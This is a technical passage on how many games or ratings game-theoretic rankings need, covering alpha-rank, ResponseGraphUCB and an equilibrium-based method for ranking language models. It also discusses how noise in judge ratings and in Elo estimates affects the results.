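*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, by Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, studies how much data alpha-rank needs. For the limiting form, every payoff error must be smaller than half the smallest payoff difference, Δ, that a switch can produce. For win rates this gives:

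games per cell > 2 ln(2k/d)/Δ²

As before, d is the permitted failure probability and k is the number of estimated payoffs. With ten agents, k is 200, counting both sides' payoffs. For d = 0.05, about 7,200 games per cell are required if the smallest difference is five percentage points, and about 180,000 if it is one point. If any difference is zero, no number of games is enough. A finite α makes the ranking change smoothly with the payoffs, but the number of games the theory requires then grows exponentially with α.

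The main example is a published table of win rates between ten agents that had learned to play simulated soccer. Rowland and colleagues treated these win rates as exact and drew random wins and losses from them. They also calculated how far each agent's ranking weight could move as the average width of the payoff intervals grew from 0 to 0.2. In an even matchup, 100 games give a width of roughly 0.2, and a width of 0.01 would take about 38,000 games.

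To find an agent's highest possible weight, the calculation sets the direction of every uncertain comparison so that play returns to that agent as quickly as possible. For the lowest weight, it sets them so that play returns as slowly as possible. The directions must all be consistent with a single payoff table, which could make the problem very hard. Rowland and colleagues prove that ignoring this requirement doesn't change the answer, so standard shortest-path methods can solve the problem.

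Their sampling method, ResponseGraphUCB, simulates games only for comparisons that are still in doubt. It keeps a confidence interval for every payoff and settles a comparison when the intervals of the two payoffs no longer overlap. The soccer table has 900 comparisons, 45 for each of the ten columns and 45 for each of the ten rows. All the versions with strict stopping rules reached the limit of 100,000 games, an average of 1,000 per cell.

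The sampler that Rowland and colleagues focus on picks an unsettled comparison at random and simulates games until it is settled at a required confidence level. Raising that level sometimes increased the total number of errors, because a few close comparisons used most of the simulation budget and many others came out wrong. A lower level spread the games across more comparisons.

Combining Clopper–Pearson intervals with a relaxed stopping rule reduced the number of matches needed the most. In randomly generated win-or-loss games, this version needed roughly a tenth as many matches as the others, with a reasonably low error rate. Those games excluded win probabilities close to 50 per cent, so the reduction may be smaller for agents of similar strength. Rankings varied more from run to run in a three-player poker example than in soccer. Rowland and colleagues think this may be because more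 of the payoff differences in poker were close to zero.

### Ranking language models

Public leaderboards for language models usually collect votes on which of two answers is better and convert them into Elo ratings. These ratings depend on the mix of questions, just as an average win rate depends on the mix of opponents. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, instead rate models with a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model. The king wants its model's answer to be the better one, the rebel wants the reverse, and the prompt player wants the two answers to differ in quality as much as possible. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by switching to it from the king's equilibrium strategy.

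Liu and colleagues applied this to 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model did badly. That model's Elo rank had dropped sharply by 250 copies, but its equilibrium rank stayed the same even with 500.

For every prompt and pair of models, they collected eight ratings from the judge, four with the answers in each order, to offset any preference for one position. They then averaged the ratings and solved the resulting game. The final ranking does not account for the variation among the eight ratings.

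That variation could bias the choice of prompts. The prompt player's payoff is the size of the difference between two answers, regardless of which is better, and noise makes the estimated size too large on average. Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge picks a clear winner at random, scored as 1 or −1. The average of eight ratings will typically be about 0.27 away from zero, so the prompt appears to separate the models when it doesn't. The prompt player then favours the prompts where this error is largest.

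Noise also weakens the protection against duplicates, which is exact only when the copies have identical payoffs. If the judge rated two copies of a prompt separately, their payoffs would differ slightly. Liu and colleagues report that rankings degrade gradually with near-copies. They also warn that the judge may favor its own answers, an error that more ratings would not remove.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) accounts for sampling error when it ranks models by Elo rating. It uses 1,855 strategy games across 28 pairings and finds no sign that the results of successive games depend on one another. By Hoeffding's bound, it takes 356 games to detect a 50-point rating difference, which means a win rate of about 57 per cent. The average pairing has only 66 games, so the paper combines results across pairings and uses a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty.

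The bootstrap gives a median standard deviation of 40 Elo points for a model's rating. If the errors of two such ratings are independent, the difference between them has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 111 points. Combining results across pairings makes each rating more precise, but a 50-point gap between two typical models could still easily be due to chance.
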